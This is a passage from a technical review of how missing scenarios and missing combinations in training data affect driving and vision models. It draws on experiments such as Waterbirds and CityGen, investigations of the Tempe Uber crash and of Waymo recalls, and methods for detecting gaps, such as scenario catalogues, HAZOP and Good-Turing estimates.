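The loss can also depend on direction. Going from night to day caused a 67% loss, more than twice the loss from day to night. Losses from separate changes don't simply add up either. Changing from rural day to urban night caused a 29% loss, slightly less than either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore some of the edges that darkness hides.

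A city absent from the training data is another kind of missing scenario. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on only the Singapore portion of the nuScenes data set and tested them in Boston against models trained on both cities. The Singapore-only detector scored 10.18 in mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, while the detector trained on both cities scored 16.45. For segmentation, which here means labelling the parts of a bird's-eye map, the scores were 43.47 and 76.01. Planning worsened less, with a collision rate of 0.442% for Singapore-only training and 0.373% for training on both cities.

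Factors other than the city account for some of that difference. The Singapore-only models had 12,435 training samples and the others 28,130. Quantity probably isn't the main cause, though, because when Qian and colleagues later cut the real Singapore data by 80%, detection fell by less than two points. (Those models also had synthetic Boston-style images, so the check is indirect.) Possible overlap between the training and test data is a more serious worry. The paper describes the comparison models as trained on the full nuScenes data set and the test as covering all Boston scenes. If both descriptions are true, the comparison models were trained on some of the test scenes, which would exaggerate the gap.

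*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on a planner trained only in Boston. Its predicted path was off by an average of 0.61 metres there and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Without a planner trained in Singapore for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the increase came from unfamiliarity rather than harder streets.

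The worst results come from agents that learned by trial and error in a single simulated town. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three such agents completed on average 5.8%, 6.8% and 14.3% of their tasks in four other towns. The agent with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. So the model that loses the most accuracy in a missing scenario doesn't necessarily do the most harm there.

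### Road users and obstacles left out

The performance of Mallak and Maalouf's policies fell by only 10% when cars were replaced with animals, which the basic training data lacked. This was a third of the drop at night, but it is little evidence that the policies recognised the animals. As Mallak and Maalouf point out, a different road user changes the meaning of the scene more than its geometry, which is what a policy needs if it mainly steers along the road.

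The result can be very different for a planner that has to react to the missing object. *Fail2Drive* (2026) provides 100 pairs of simulated routes for measuring this. Both routes in a pair have the same road layout, starting points and traffic goals, but one has a change that standard tests in the CARLA driving simulator lack, such as a new type of obstacle or parked vehicles at unusual angles. The difference in score within each pair measures the effect of that change separately from the difficulty of the road.

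On one of these routes, a vehicle blocks the whole road, which does not happen on the usual CARLA routes. According to *RoG-DAgger* (2026), the existing driving model SimLingo often keeps its speed and hits the vehicle, while the paper's own model slows down and stops. The proposed explanation, which is only a hypothesis, is that extra training on the moments just before its own driving went wrong taught the paper's model to stop for anything in its path. This fits the general pattern that a model can cope with a missing element if the training data contain something that calls for the same response.

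### A table with one empty cell

A missing combination creates a different problem, because a wrong rule can fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues made this widely known in 2019 with Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds in which photographs of birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Waterbirds on land are rare in the original dataset. If they were absent altogether, the rule that any bird on land is a landbird would fit every training example.

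| Bird | Background | In the training data? | Answer from shape alone | Answer from shape and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | Yes | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Landbird | Land | Yes | Landbird | Landbird |
| Landbird | Water | Yes | Landbird | Landbird |
| Waterbird | Land | No | Waterbird | Landbird |

The rule in the fourth column uses only the bird. The rule in the last column predicts "waterbird" if the bird has a waterbird's shape and there is water behind it, and "landbird" otherwise. Both rules get every training example right, so both have zero loss, and the data gives no reason to prefer either. They disagree only on waterbirds on land. A rule that depends on an incidental feature, here the background, is called a shortcut.

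If the training data has no waterbirds on land but still has landbirds on water, a model that used only the background would mislabel those landbirds as waterbirds, and training would penalise the error. If landbirds on water were missing too, every waterbird would be on water and every landbird on land, so a model could predict every training label from the background without using any features of the bird.

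In driving, a detector whose night training images contain no cyclists can learn that a bicycle shape means "cyclist" only in daylight. This rule will cause no errors on the training data or on test data from the same drives.

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) removed one cell at a time from the training and validation data of several datasets, left the test data unchanged, and recorded accuracy on the worst-performing group. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy averaged 43.0% across these removals, compared with 62.3% when no cell was removed. When waterbirds on land were the missing cell, worst-group accuracy was 38.3% while average accuracy was 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily miss the low score.

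The drop in worst-group accuracy varied widely between datasets. In a dataset of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, it fell only from 63.0% to 60.5%. In a dataset of sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.0% to 7.5%. Contradictions in that dataset often contain words such as "not", which the model can use as a shortcut.

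Removing a cell can even improve performance. When the training data had no images of landbirds on land, the worst group in Waterbirds scored 67.0%, better than with all four cells present. Removing those images probably weakened the association between land and landbirds that had misled the model.

### When a model can fill the empty cell

Researchers call the ability to handle unseen combinations of familiar things compositional generalisation. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a model can achieve it if each attribute makes a separate contribution to how likely an image is. In their terms, each attribute has an energy, a number that is lower the better the image fits it, and the energies add up. The missing cell then follows from the other three:

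log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | waterbird, water) − log p(x | landbird, water) + log p(x | landbird, land) + constant

Here p(x | waterbird, land) is the probability of image x given a waterbird on land. Subtracting the second term on the right from the first removes the water and leaves the difference between a waterbird and a landbird. Adding that difference to a landbird on land gives a waterbird on land.

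This works only if the cells in the data connect the two attributes. In the example, they do, because both kinds of bird appear on water and landbirds appear on both backgrounds. If the data held only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, nothing would connect those two cells, and there would be no way to work out either missing one. Mahajan and colleagues show that their method has a strict limit of this kind, since it can't recover combinations that the arithmetic doesn't reach.

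With more attributes, the connected cells can be a small share of the total. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, for m attributes with d values each, if d is large enough, 2c(md + d log d) randomly drawn combinations are enough to reach all the others with probability above 1 − 1/c. Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and about 2,900 draws would be enough to reach the rest with probability above 95%. That figure is only a rough guide, because ten values may not be large enough for the proof to apply.

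For road scenes, the assumption most likely to fail is that contributions add up. A cyclist on an unlit road may look like little more than a lamp and a reflector. Neither daytime cyclists nor night-time pedestrians look like that, so adding and subtracting their features might not produce those of a night-time cyclist. The assumption is more plausible for a cyclist in light rain.

Ordinary training doesn't use this arithmetic even when it applies. Mahajan and colleagues' method, which does use it, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a missing cell from 43.0% to 78.7%. The method reached 86.0% when every cell was present.

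How well an ordinarily trained model handles a missing combination depends mostly on how many other combinations its training data includes. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) showed this in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, using images of vehicles from different angles, including 15,000 computer-generated pictures of five car models in five ranges of viewing angle. They held out some pairs of category and viewpoint and trained networks on varying numbers of the other pairs, keeping the total number of images the same. Training on more pairs raised accuracy on the held-out pairs but lowered it somewhat on familiar ones. Networks that learned category and viewpoint separately also did much better on unseen pairs than networks that shared layers between the two tasks.

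In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) directly tested the effect of data quantity. In one experiment, they paired each of three values of one attribute, such as colour, with only one of three values of another, such as shape. Even with four times as many images, accuracy was 60–80% lower on unseen pairs than on familiar ones. This is the result to expect from the table, since the two attributes were perfectly correlated and more images of the same pairs couldn't separate them.

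When Uselis and colleagues paired each value of one attribute with two values of the other, so that the training data held six of the nine possible pairs, the accuracy of networks trained from scratch still fell by 27–95% on the remaining three. For one attribute in each data set, the drop was only 3–17%. With larger tables of pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs passed 90% on most data sets only after the network had seen more than three quarters of all pairs. If anything, these results are optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

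They also prove that only two pairs per value can be enough if the network's internal representation of a pair is a sum of separate parts, one for each value, and those parts are sufficiently independent. For ten kinds of road user and ten lighting conditions, that would be 20 suitably linked pairs out of 100. But in their experiments, a strongly additive representation appeared only after training on most of the pairs.

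*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions from more than 5,000 training runs on six image collections. Nearly all the models were perfect on familiar combinations, and accuracy usually fell as the unseen combinations shared fewer attributes with the training data. On four of the six collections, ResNet-18, a standard network, identified every attribute correctly in only 11% to 42% of the unseen cases. Giving each attribute its own first layer raised accuracy by 23 points on average. This result supports Madan and colleagues' earlier finding about separate networks, and the change adds much less to model size than separate networks do.

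### Whether pretraining closes the gaps

Madan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, but many developers now adapt a model already trained on millions of images, often from the web, to their task. Those images may include night-time cyclists even if the developer's own data contain none.

Mallak and Maalouf found a large benefit from using pretrained image models. Policies built on features from CLIP, DINO or BLIP-2 succeeded in about 82–90% of drives when one to three conditions changed, while the transformer trained from scratch succeeded in 49% when three changed. BLIP-2 performed best but took more than two seconds per decision, which is far too slow for a car. DINO and CLIP kept most of the benefit and took a small fraction of that time.

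The benefit was uneven, however. A BLIP-2 policy trained only on daytime rural driving succeeded in 92.1% of drives on rural roads at night but in only 60.6% on urban roads by day. Adding rural night recordings to the training data raised the urban figure to 70.1%, even though the data still included no urban driving. Varying one condition in training, such as time of day, can apparently help a policy handle a gap in another, such as road setting.

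Much of this success may come from pretraining data that already contained the supposedly missing scenario. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined why CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, copes so well with drawings and paintings. The study found at least 16 million drawings, paintings or similar renditions in a web collection of about 200 million images. When CLIP was trained on 57 million natural images alone, its performance on renditions dropped markedly.

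If a developer relies on pretraining to cover night-time cyclists, the pretraining data become part of the evidence for completeness, and the developer may be unable to inspect them. A dataset's size alone is weak evidence of its coverage. Uselis and colleagues examined a web collection of 400 million images and found that most noun-adjective pairings were rare or absent, including plausible ones such as "melted apple".

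Studies disagree about whether pretraining helps with missing combinations. Uselis and colleagues found that every pretrained model they tested did better on unseen pairs than a network trained from scratch, though all of the pretrained models still improved when the training data included more pairs. Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch. The results may differ because Uselis and colleagues left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, whereas Camposampiero and colleagues retrained the network itself. Retraining on incomplete data could overwrite features that would have handled the missing combinations.

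But retraining doesn't always do that. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), a retrained CLIP identified 91.2% of single objects in unseen combinations of colour and shape, compared with 95.6% in familiar ones. The accuracy of ViLT, another model that combines images and text, fell from 95.9% to 63.5% on the corresponding validation sets. CLIP's original training data from the web probably included many of these combinations, so they may have been missing only from the retraining data.

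In February 2026, *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* still described scaling alone as insufficient, and accuracy as dependent on how often and how variedly things appear in pretraining data. But CLIP, DINO and BLIP-2 date from 2021 to 2023, and none of these experiments shows how the largest models of late 2026 would handle the same gaps.

### Which gap costs more accuracy

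The fairest comparison tests both kinds of gap on the same images. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training versions of CLIP on photographs plus several styles of artwork. The training data for one version had no sketches, which made sketches a missing scenario. The data for another had sketches of some objects but not of the test objects, which made sketches of the test objects a missing combination. The data for a third also included sketches of the test objects. Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with clip art.

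| Training data | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Whole style missing | 27.4% | 30.1% |
| Style present, tested objects missing from it | 27.6% | 28.1% |
| Style present, tested objects included | 36.6% | 44.3% |

Both gaps lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Adding sketches of other objects didn't help with the missing ones, and accuracy was two points lower than with no sketches.

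Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to expect only the limited set of objects shown in the training sketches. The test sketches showed other objects. To check, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of objects that were never possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, well above the result with no training sketches. So partial coverage of a scenario can help a lot, but not if it teaches the model that certain answers don't occur there.

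A developer who fills in a missing night scenario with images of drivers and pedestrians but no cyclists runs the same risk. The model will get better at finding drivers and pedestrians in the dark, but it may also learn never to classify anything in the dark as a cyclist.

Other studies that seem to rank the gaps compare different things. Mallak and Maalouf found that leaving night out of training reduced performance three times as much as leaving out animals, on a task that mostly tests steering. Camposampiero and colleagues found that no model could handle attribute values absent from training, while many could handle some unseen combinations. But their models had to name the missing value, whereas a pedestrian detector doesn't have to identify night to work at night. A classifier gets no examples to teach it a label that is absent from training.

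The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that missing scenarios reduce accuracy more than missing elements, or the reverse. Accuracy tends to fall sharply when the missing cases look very different from everything in the data, as with a new city, or when the gap makes an incidental feature predict the answer, as with the waterbirds. An unfamiliar scenario that resembles a familiar one, such as light rain, may lower it only slightly. None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle the question for road users. It would remove all night images from one copy of a data set and only the night-time cyclists from another, then test the model trained on each copy on cyclists at night.

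## What have failures in service shown?

After a failure on the road, investigators have to work backwards from what the vehicle did, unlike researchers running an experiment, who know what they removed from the training data. A car that drives at a pedestrian may have failed to recognise her, predicted her path wrongly, or chosen a bad manoeuvre despite getting both right. Developers may train a model for any of these steps or write the rules by hand, so a gap in the data is only one of several possible causes.

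### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber Advanced Technologies Group test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates U.S. transport accidents, reconstructed how the automated driving system had classified her. The system labeled unknown objects "other".

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
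|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

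By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent manoeuvres. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only soften a crash, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

NTSB gave three reasons why the system failed to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. And it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual document from the same investigation, "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

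That sentence describes a design assumption and does not prove that a scenario was missing from the training data. The system gave each class of object a typical goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane, but it gave a pedestrian away from a crosswalk no goal. More recordings of people crossing mid-block would not by themselves have changed that. Uber probably had such recordings already, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators said they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. This does not show whether Uber trained on any of those recordings.

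Of the three reasons, the failure to classify her is the most likely to involve a gap in the training data. The data may have contained pedestrians at night and bicycles at night, but not the combination of a person pushing a bicycle at night. The sequence of labels also fits two other explanations. She was more than 100 metres away when the radar first detected her, and a lidar gets few reflections from a person at that distance. The system also gave some sensors priority over others when it combined their data, which could have caused the failure.

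The classification error and the design assumption also made each other worse. The system could predict a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. A better classifier might therefore have prevented the crash despite the assumption about crosswalks, and so might a system that kept its tracking history when the labels were wrong.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This result doesn't identify the cause, because Uber had changed path prediction, emergency braking and other functions at once.

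Uber's changes let the software consider that a pedestrian might be crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also stopped switching off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. When it resumed road tests in December 2018, it limited them to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. The software's faults would have mattered less in Tempe if the human operator had been watching the road instead of streaming a television show. NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

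### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The investigation covers about 2,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the form that opened the case.

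Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. It explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a standard NHTSA form completed by the manufacturer. The robotaxis had stopped or begun to stop for school buses, then moved off while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. They already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, and after that it sometimes calculated that the robotaxi was in the bus's way.

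If this account is right, the perception data probably had no relevant gap, because the car had detected the bus and yielded to it. The planning software prioritized keeping out of the bus's way over staying still. A data gap could still have contributed if Waymo had trained the new prediction method on too few stopped buses, but the recall report gives no details of the method.

Waymo updated every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But its vehicles kept illegally passing school buses, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe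 into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

Some of the incidents seem to have had other causes. Waymo said the bus in Atlanta was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. In that case the relevant element is occlusion, because a model trained only on buses with visible signals might never learn that a stopped bus with hidden signals also calls for caution.

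NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty robotaxi stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

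The immediate cause was a human mistake, but the system probably would not have sent the question if it had classified the signals with confidence. A developer might expect low confidence if the training data held few examples of that light pattern. Waymo has also worked with the district on "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", in the words of a company statement quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This data collection is the closest these driving cases come to evidence of a missing element, but it is weak evidence because a company might collect such data to test a model or to add to examples it already has.

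### Floods, roadworks and a power cut

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

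The system detected the water, so flooding can't have been wholly unfamiliar to it, but it responded wrongly. Waymo describes the defect as limited to faster roads. One possible cause is a badly chosen rule or threshold in the planning software. Another, if Waymo trains its planner on examples, is that the training data lacked examples of deep water on fast roads. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This reduces the risk whichever explanation is correct, so its success wouldn't help identify the cause.

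Perception is a more plausible cause of the failures at freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April 2026, robotaxis in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the other seven, all on 18 May, robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed those seven to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which allows for either cause or both. A failure of recognition could come from missing training examples, while a wrong priority is more likely a planning fault.

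Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and issued an update that changed both what the cars recognise and what they prioritise. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company issued another recall days after the ban. That recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

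The new incidents could equally have happened because the June update taught the system about only some kinds of lane closure or because the system's priorities were still wrong.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a different kind of failure. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At some signals, however, a car sends a request for human confirmation before it proceeds. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported after a public hearing that at least three cars hindered the emergency services and that one of these delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

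Dark traffic signals were evidently a covered scenario. The failure occurred because hundreds of streets went dark at once, which overloaded the people supporting the fleet. A training set of single drives could include every kind of dark junction and still contain no sign that such an overload was possible.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Medical systems can also be used in conditions that their developers did not plan for. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how 11 clinics in Thailand used the company's model for detecting diabetic eye disease. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and the software graded the pictures. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken, and bright light shrinks the pupil, which spoils the photograph.

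The software rejected photographs from busy, poorly equipped clinics because of a deliberate quality check, which kept the model from giving unreliable grades. These rejections can therefore look like a missing scenario even though the check was working as intended. The clinics then had to refer the patients to a specialist elsewhere, sometimes needlessly. Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images before any referral. This change left the model and its training data as they were, so it doesn't show whether the model could have learned to grade such images from more examples.

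### Tracing a failure to the data

Investigators rarely see the training set. Uber gave the NTSB the sensor data and video from the fatal trip, which show how the system behaved but not what data it was trained on. Waymo's recall reports on school buses, floods and roadworks give software dates, incidents and remedies, but do not describe the training data. The standard form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank in all three reports, although it explained the school-bus fault under another heading.

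To establish that a gap existed, an investigator would need the exact version of the training set used to train the software that failed, because developers often add the incident and similar ones soon afterwards. The investigator would then search the images and sensor recordings as well as the labels, since an annotator may have missed the relevant object. For the Tempe crash, that would mean looking for people pushing bicycles at night, seen from the side.

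Even if the search found nothing, that would not prove that the gap caused the crash, because models sometimes handle cases they have never seen. The system's internal logs would help narrow down the cause. An investigator could replay the Tempe recording with the label fixed as "pedestrian" from the first detection. If the system still failed to predict that the woman would cross, the fault would lie at least partly in the steps after classification.

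If the fixed label did prevent the crash, the developer could retrain the original model with examples of the missing case, changing nothing else, and retrain a second copy with the same number of unrelated examples as a control. Training involves chance, so each version would need several runs. If the models given the missing case usually classified the woman correctly and the controls usually didn't, missing data would be the best explanation. Uber's replay of the crash data came close to such a test, but the newer software differed from the original in too many ways.

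## How can missing scenarios be found?

Developers need to find missing scenarios before deployment, because discovering them after a crash is too late. They can compare the training data with a list of what the data should contain, or estimate from the data how much is missing. Both methods require identifying which scenario each recording shows, and developers with tens of thousands of recordings increasingly use software to do this.

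### Catalogues of scenarios

The most direct check is to list the scenarios in the ODD, sort the recordings into them, and see which scenarios have no recordings. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) automates this check. It expresses each feature of a drive as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, so that a program can decide whether a recording has the feature. It arranges the features in a tree that divides the ODD into scenario classes. In a trial with simulated city driving, the recordings covered every class for some trees but not for others.

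A developer can only notice an empty class if the tree includes it. Wiesbrock considers it impossible to enumerate every driving situation and thinks that ODDs are too complex for tree-like structures. A car can also encounter conditions outside its ODD. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes the target operational domain, the real-world conditions that a system may encounter, as impossible to specify. A developer therefore needs some reason to believe that the catalogue leaves out nothing important.

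Experts write many scenario catalogues from experience, and others come from crash statistics. An expert's list is hard to check for completeness because experts seldom record their assumptions and reasoning. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, propose a way to make that reasoning explicit. They treat completeness as a yes-or-no property, meaning that a catalogue is or is not sufficiently complete for a given use, and coverage as a percentage expressing how far a set of scenarios or recordings represents the ODD.

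Their argument starts from the goal "the scenario concept is complete" and repeatedly breaks it into smaller subgoals. At each step, a strategy explains why meeting the subgoals would be enough to meet the goal. They test each step by looking for evidence for the counter-hypothesis that the goal fails even though the subgoals are met. If they find some, either the strategy is inadequate or the catalogue is incomplete. If the evidence refutes the counter-hypothesis, they accept the step. They also collect concerns from regulators, simulation engineers, customers and the public, and test each in the same way.

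Glasmacher and colleagues apply the method to a catalogue of city traffic as follows:

1. They limit the claim to a generic driving system that responds only to the movements of other road users, and leave perception aside.
2. They cut each drive into junctions, roundabouts and lengths of street, each lasting from when the car enters until it leaves.
3. They divide what happens in each stretch among the six layers described earlier, from the road network to digital information.
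4. For moving objects, they claim that a set of "base scenarios" is sufficient, together with combinations of them. Each base scenario involves the car and one other road user, such as a vehicle that the car is following.
5. They state the counter-hypothesis that the base scenarios are incompletely defined, and try to refute it.

Part of the refutation comes from deriving every meaningful combination from an ontology, a formal list of traffic concepts and their relations. The rest comes from running a detection rule for each base scenario over inD, a data set of 13,499 trajectories recorded at four urban junctions. The rules found 59,253 instances of base scenarios, with at least one in every second of the data. Each rule had to describe something specific, because a rule for "anything that is not a vehicle" would have put unknown objects into a known category and hidden the gap.

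This evidence is narrower than the 59,253 examples suggest. Glasmacher and colleagues say that inD is far from complete for any reasonable ODD. They also left perception aside, so following a car is the same base scenario by day, at night or in fog, and a data set without night images could pass the check. The developer of a camera-based detector would need similar evidence about lighting and weather, which Glasmacher and colleagues leave to future work. The relevant properties also depend on the sensor. For example, a catalogue for a radar can omit colour because a radar can't detect it.

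Developers can use an argument of this kind to find plausible scenarios that nobody has recorded yet. However, Glasmacher and colleagues point out that it cannot identify unforeseen scenarios, which require outside information to find. The conclusion can also become outdated when new kinds of road user or road layout appear, so developers need to repeat the comparison regularly.

### Guide words and fault trees

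A team can add entries to a catalogue through hazard analysis, by asking what could go wrong with the data. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, the team applies a fixed list of guide words to each statement of what a system should do. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend HAZOP for data sets, with guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong", and give missing night-time pedestrian data as an example of a gap it can reveal.

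Suppose the training data is required to show pedestrians crossing at junctions by day and at night. A team might get the following results.

| Guide word | Possible fault in the data | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| No | No recordings of junctions at night | Missing scenario |
| No | Junctions at night, but no pedestrians in them | Missing element |
| Less | A few night crossings, all on one well-lit street | Too few examples |
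| Wrong | Afternoon recordings with the label "night" | A gap that looks filled |

The guide words prompt people to ask about things missing from the recordings, which are hard to notice by reviewing the recordings alone. But Abbaspour and colleagues note that the method is labour-intensive, relies on expert judgement and gives only qualitative results. The team also has to think of an element, such as a wheelchair, before it can apply a guide word like "no" to it.

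They also recommend three other methods. Fault tree analysis starts from a harmful event and traces its possible causes backwards. For a crash like the one in Tempe, one branch would end at a detector whose training data had no people pushing bicycles. Analysts have to name the harmful event first, so the method is better at explaining known hazards than at discovering new ones. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts work forwards, examining how each part of the data set, or each step in preparing it, could fail and what would follow. This method may miss failures that arise from two faults together. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe control actions that arise from interactions between parts of a system. It can produce more scenarios than a team can easily rank.

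All four methods identify scenarios that may be missing, but the developer still has to turn these suspicions into checkable data requirements. Two sample requirements in the paper by Abbaspour and colleagues show how easily this step can go wrong. One calls for at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data, and the other for at least 10,000 annotated images for training and validation. In the paper's checks of the second requirement, 9,999 images fail, as do 10,000 if one lacks annotations, but 10,000 annotated images from a single sunny afternoon would pass despite covering so few conditions.

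### Estimating what is missing from what is rare

A catalogue can show which listed scenarios have no examples, but not how often a car would meet them. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the rare cases in a sample to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next case will be of a kind the sample lacks. If n is the number of recorded clips and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear in exactly one clip, then

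missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

This works because a clip set aside at random can stand in for the next case on the road. The other n − 1 clips lack its kind only if it is the sole example, which is true of f₁ of the n clips. So f₁/n estimates the chance that the next case will be of a kind missing from the data.

To confirm this algebraically, let pᵢ be the probability of kind i. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n independent clips is then Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 clips. This holds however many kinds exist and however common each one is.

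A developer can apply the estimate first to scenarios alone and then to scenarios with their elements. Suppose 20 scenarios appear only once in 10,000 independently sampled clips. The estimated mass of missing scenarios is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. The developer then classifies each clip by both its scenario and its combination of elements, and finds that 300 of these pairs appear only once. The estimated total missing mass is about 3%, and the difference of 2.8% is the mass of missing element combinations within scenarios that the data cover.

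The subtraction works because a clip that is the only one from its scenario must also be the only one with its pair. The 20 clips are therefore among the 300, and the other 280 have unique pairs but come from scenarios that appear more than once in the data. In this invented example, a developer who looked only at scenarios would report less than a tenth of the missing mass.

The estimate doesn't show which scenarios are missing, and it is imprecise when f₁ is small. The 20 could easily have been 15 or 25 by chance. The estimate also depends on three assumptions that driving data often violate.

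The clips have to be independent. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so treating each frame as a sample makes the estimate too low. At 30 frames per second, a single ten-second drive through a tunnel produces 300 frames. The tunnel is then counted 300 times instead of once, so it no longer counts towards f₁, while n grows. Counting each passage through a tunnel once removes most of this error, but repeated drives along one route are still not independent.

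The clips must also come from the conditions in which the system will work. If a fleet records only by day, the estimate applies only to daytime driving.

Finally, before counting, the developer has to set a rule for deciding whether two clips show the same kind of thing. f₁ rises if annotators create a new category for every odd clip and falls if they put odd clips into the nearest existing category.

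### One route near Amersfoort

Celin (2019) applied estimates of this kind to real driving in the master's thesis *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, done at the University of Padua with the Dutch research organisation TNO. Twenty people drove a fixed 46 km route near Amersfoort, in daytime and dry weather. Celin divided the road around the car into 12 cells, reaching 15 metres ahead and behind, and recorded which cells held another vehicle. With at most six vehicles, 2,510 arrangements are possible.

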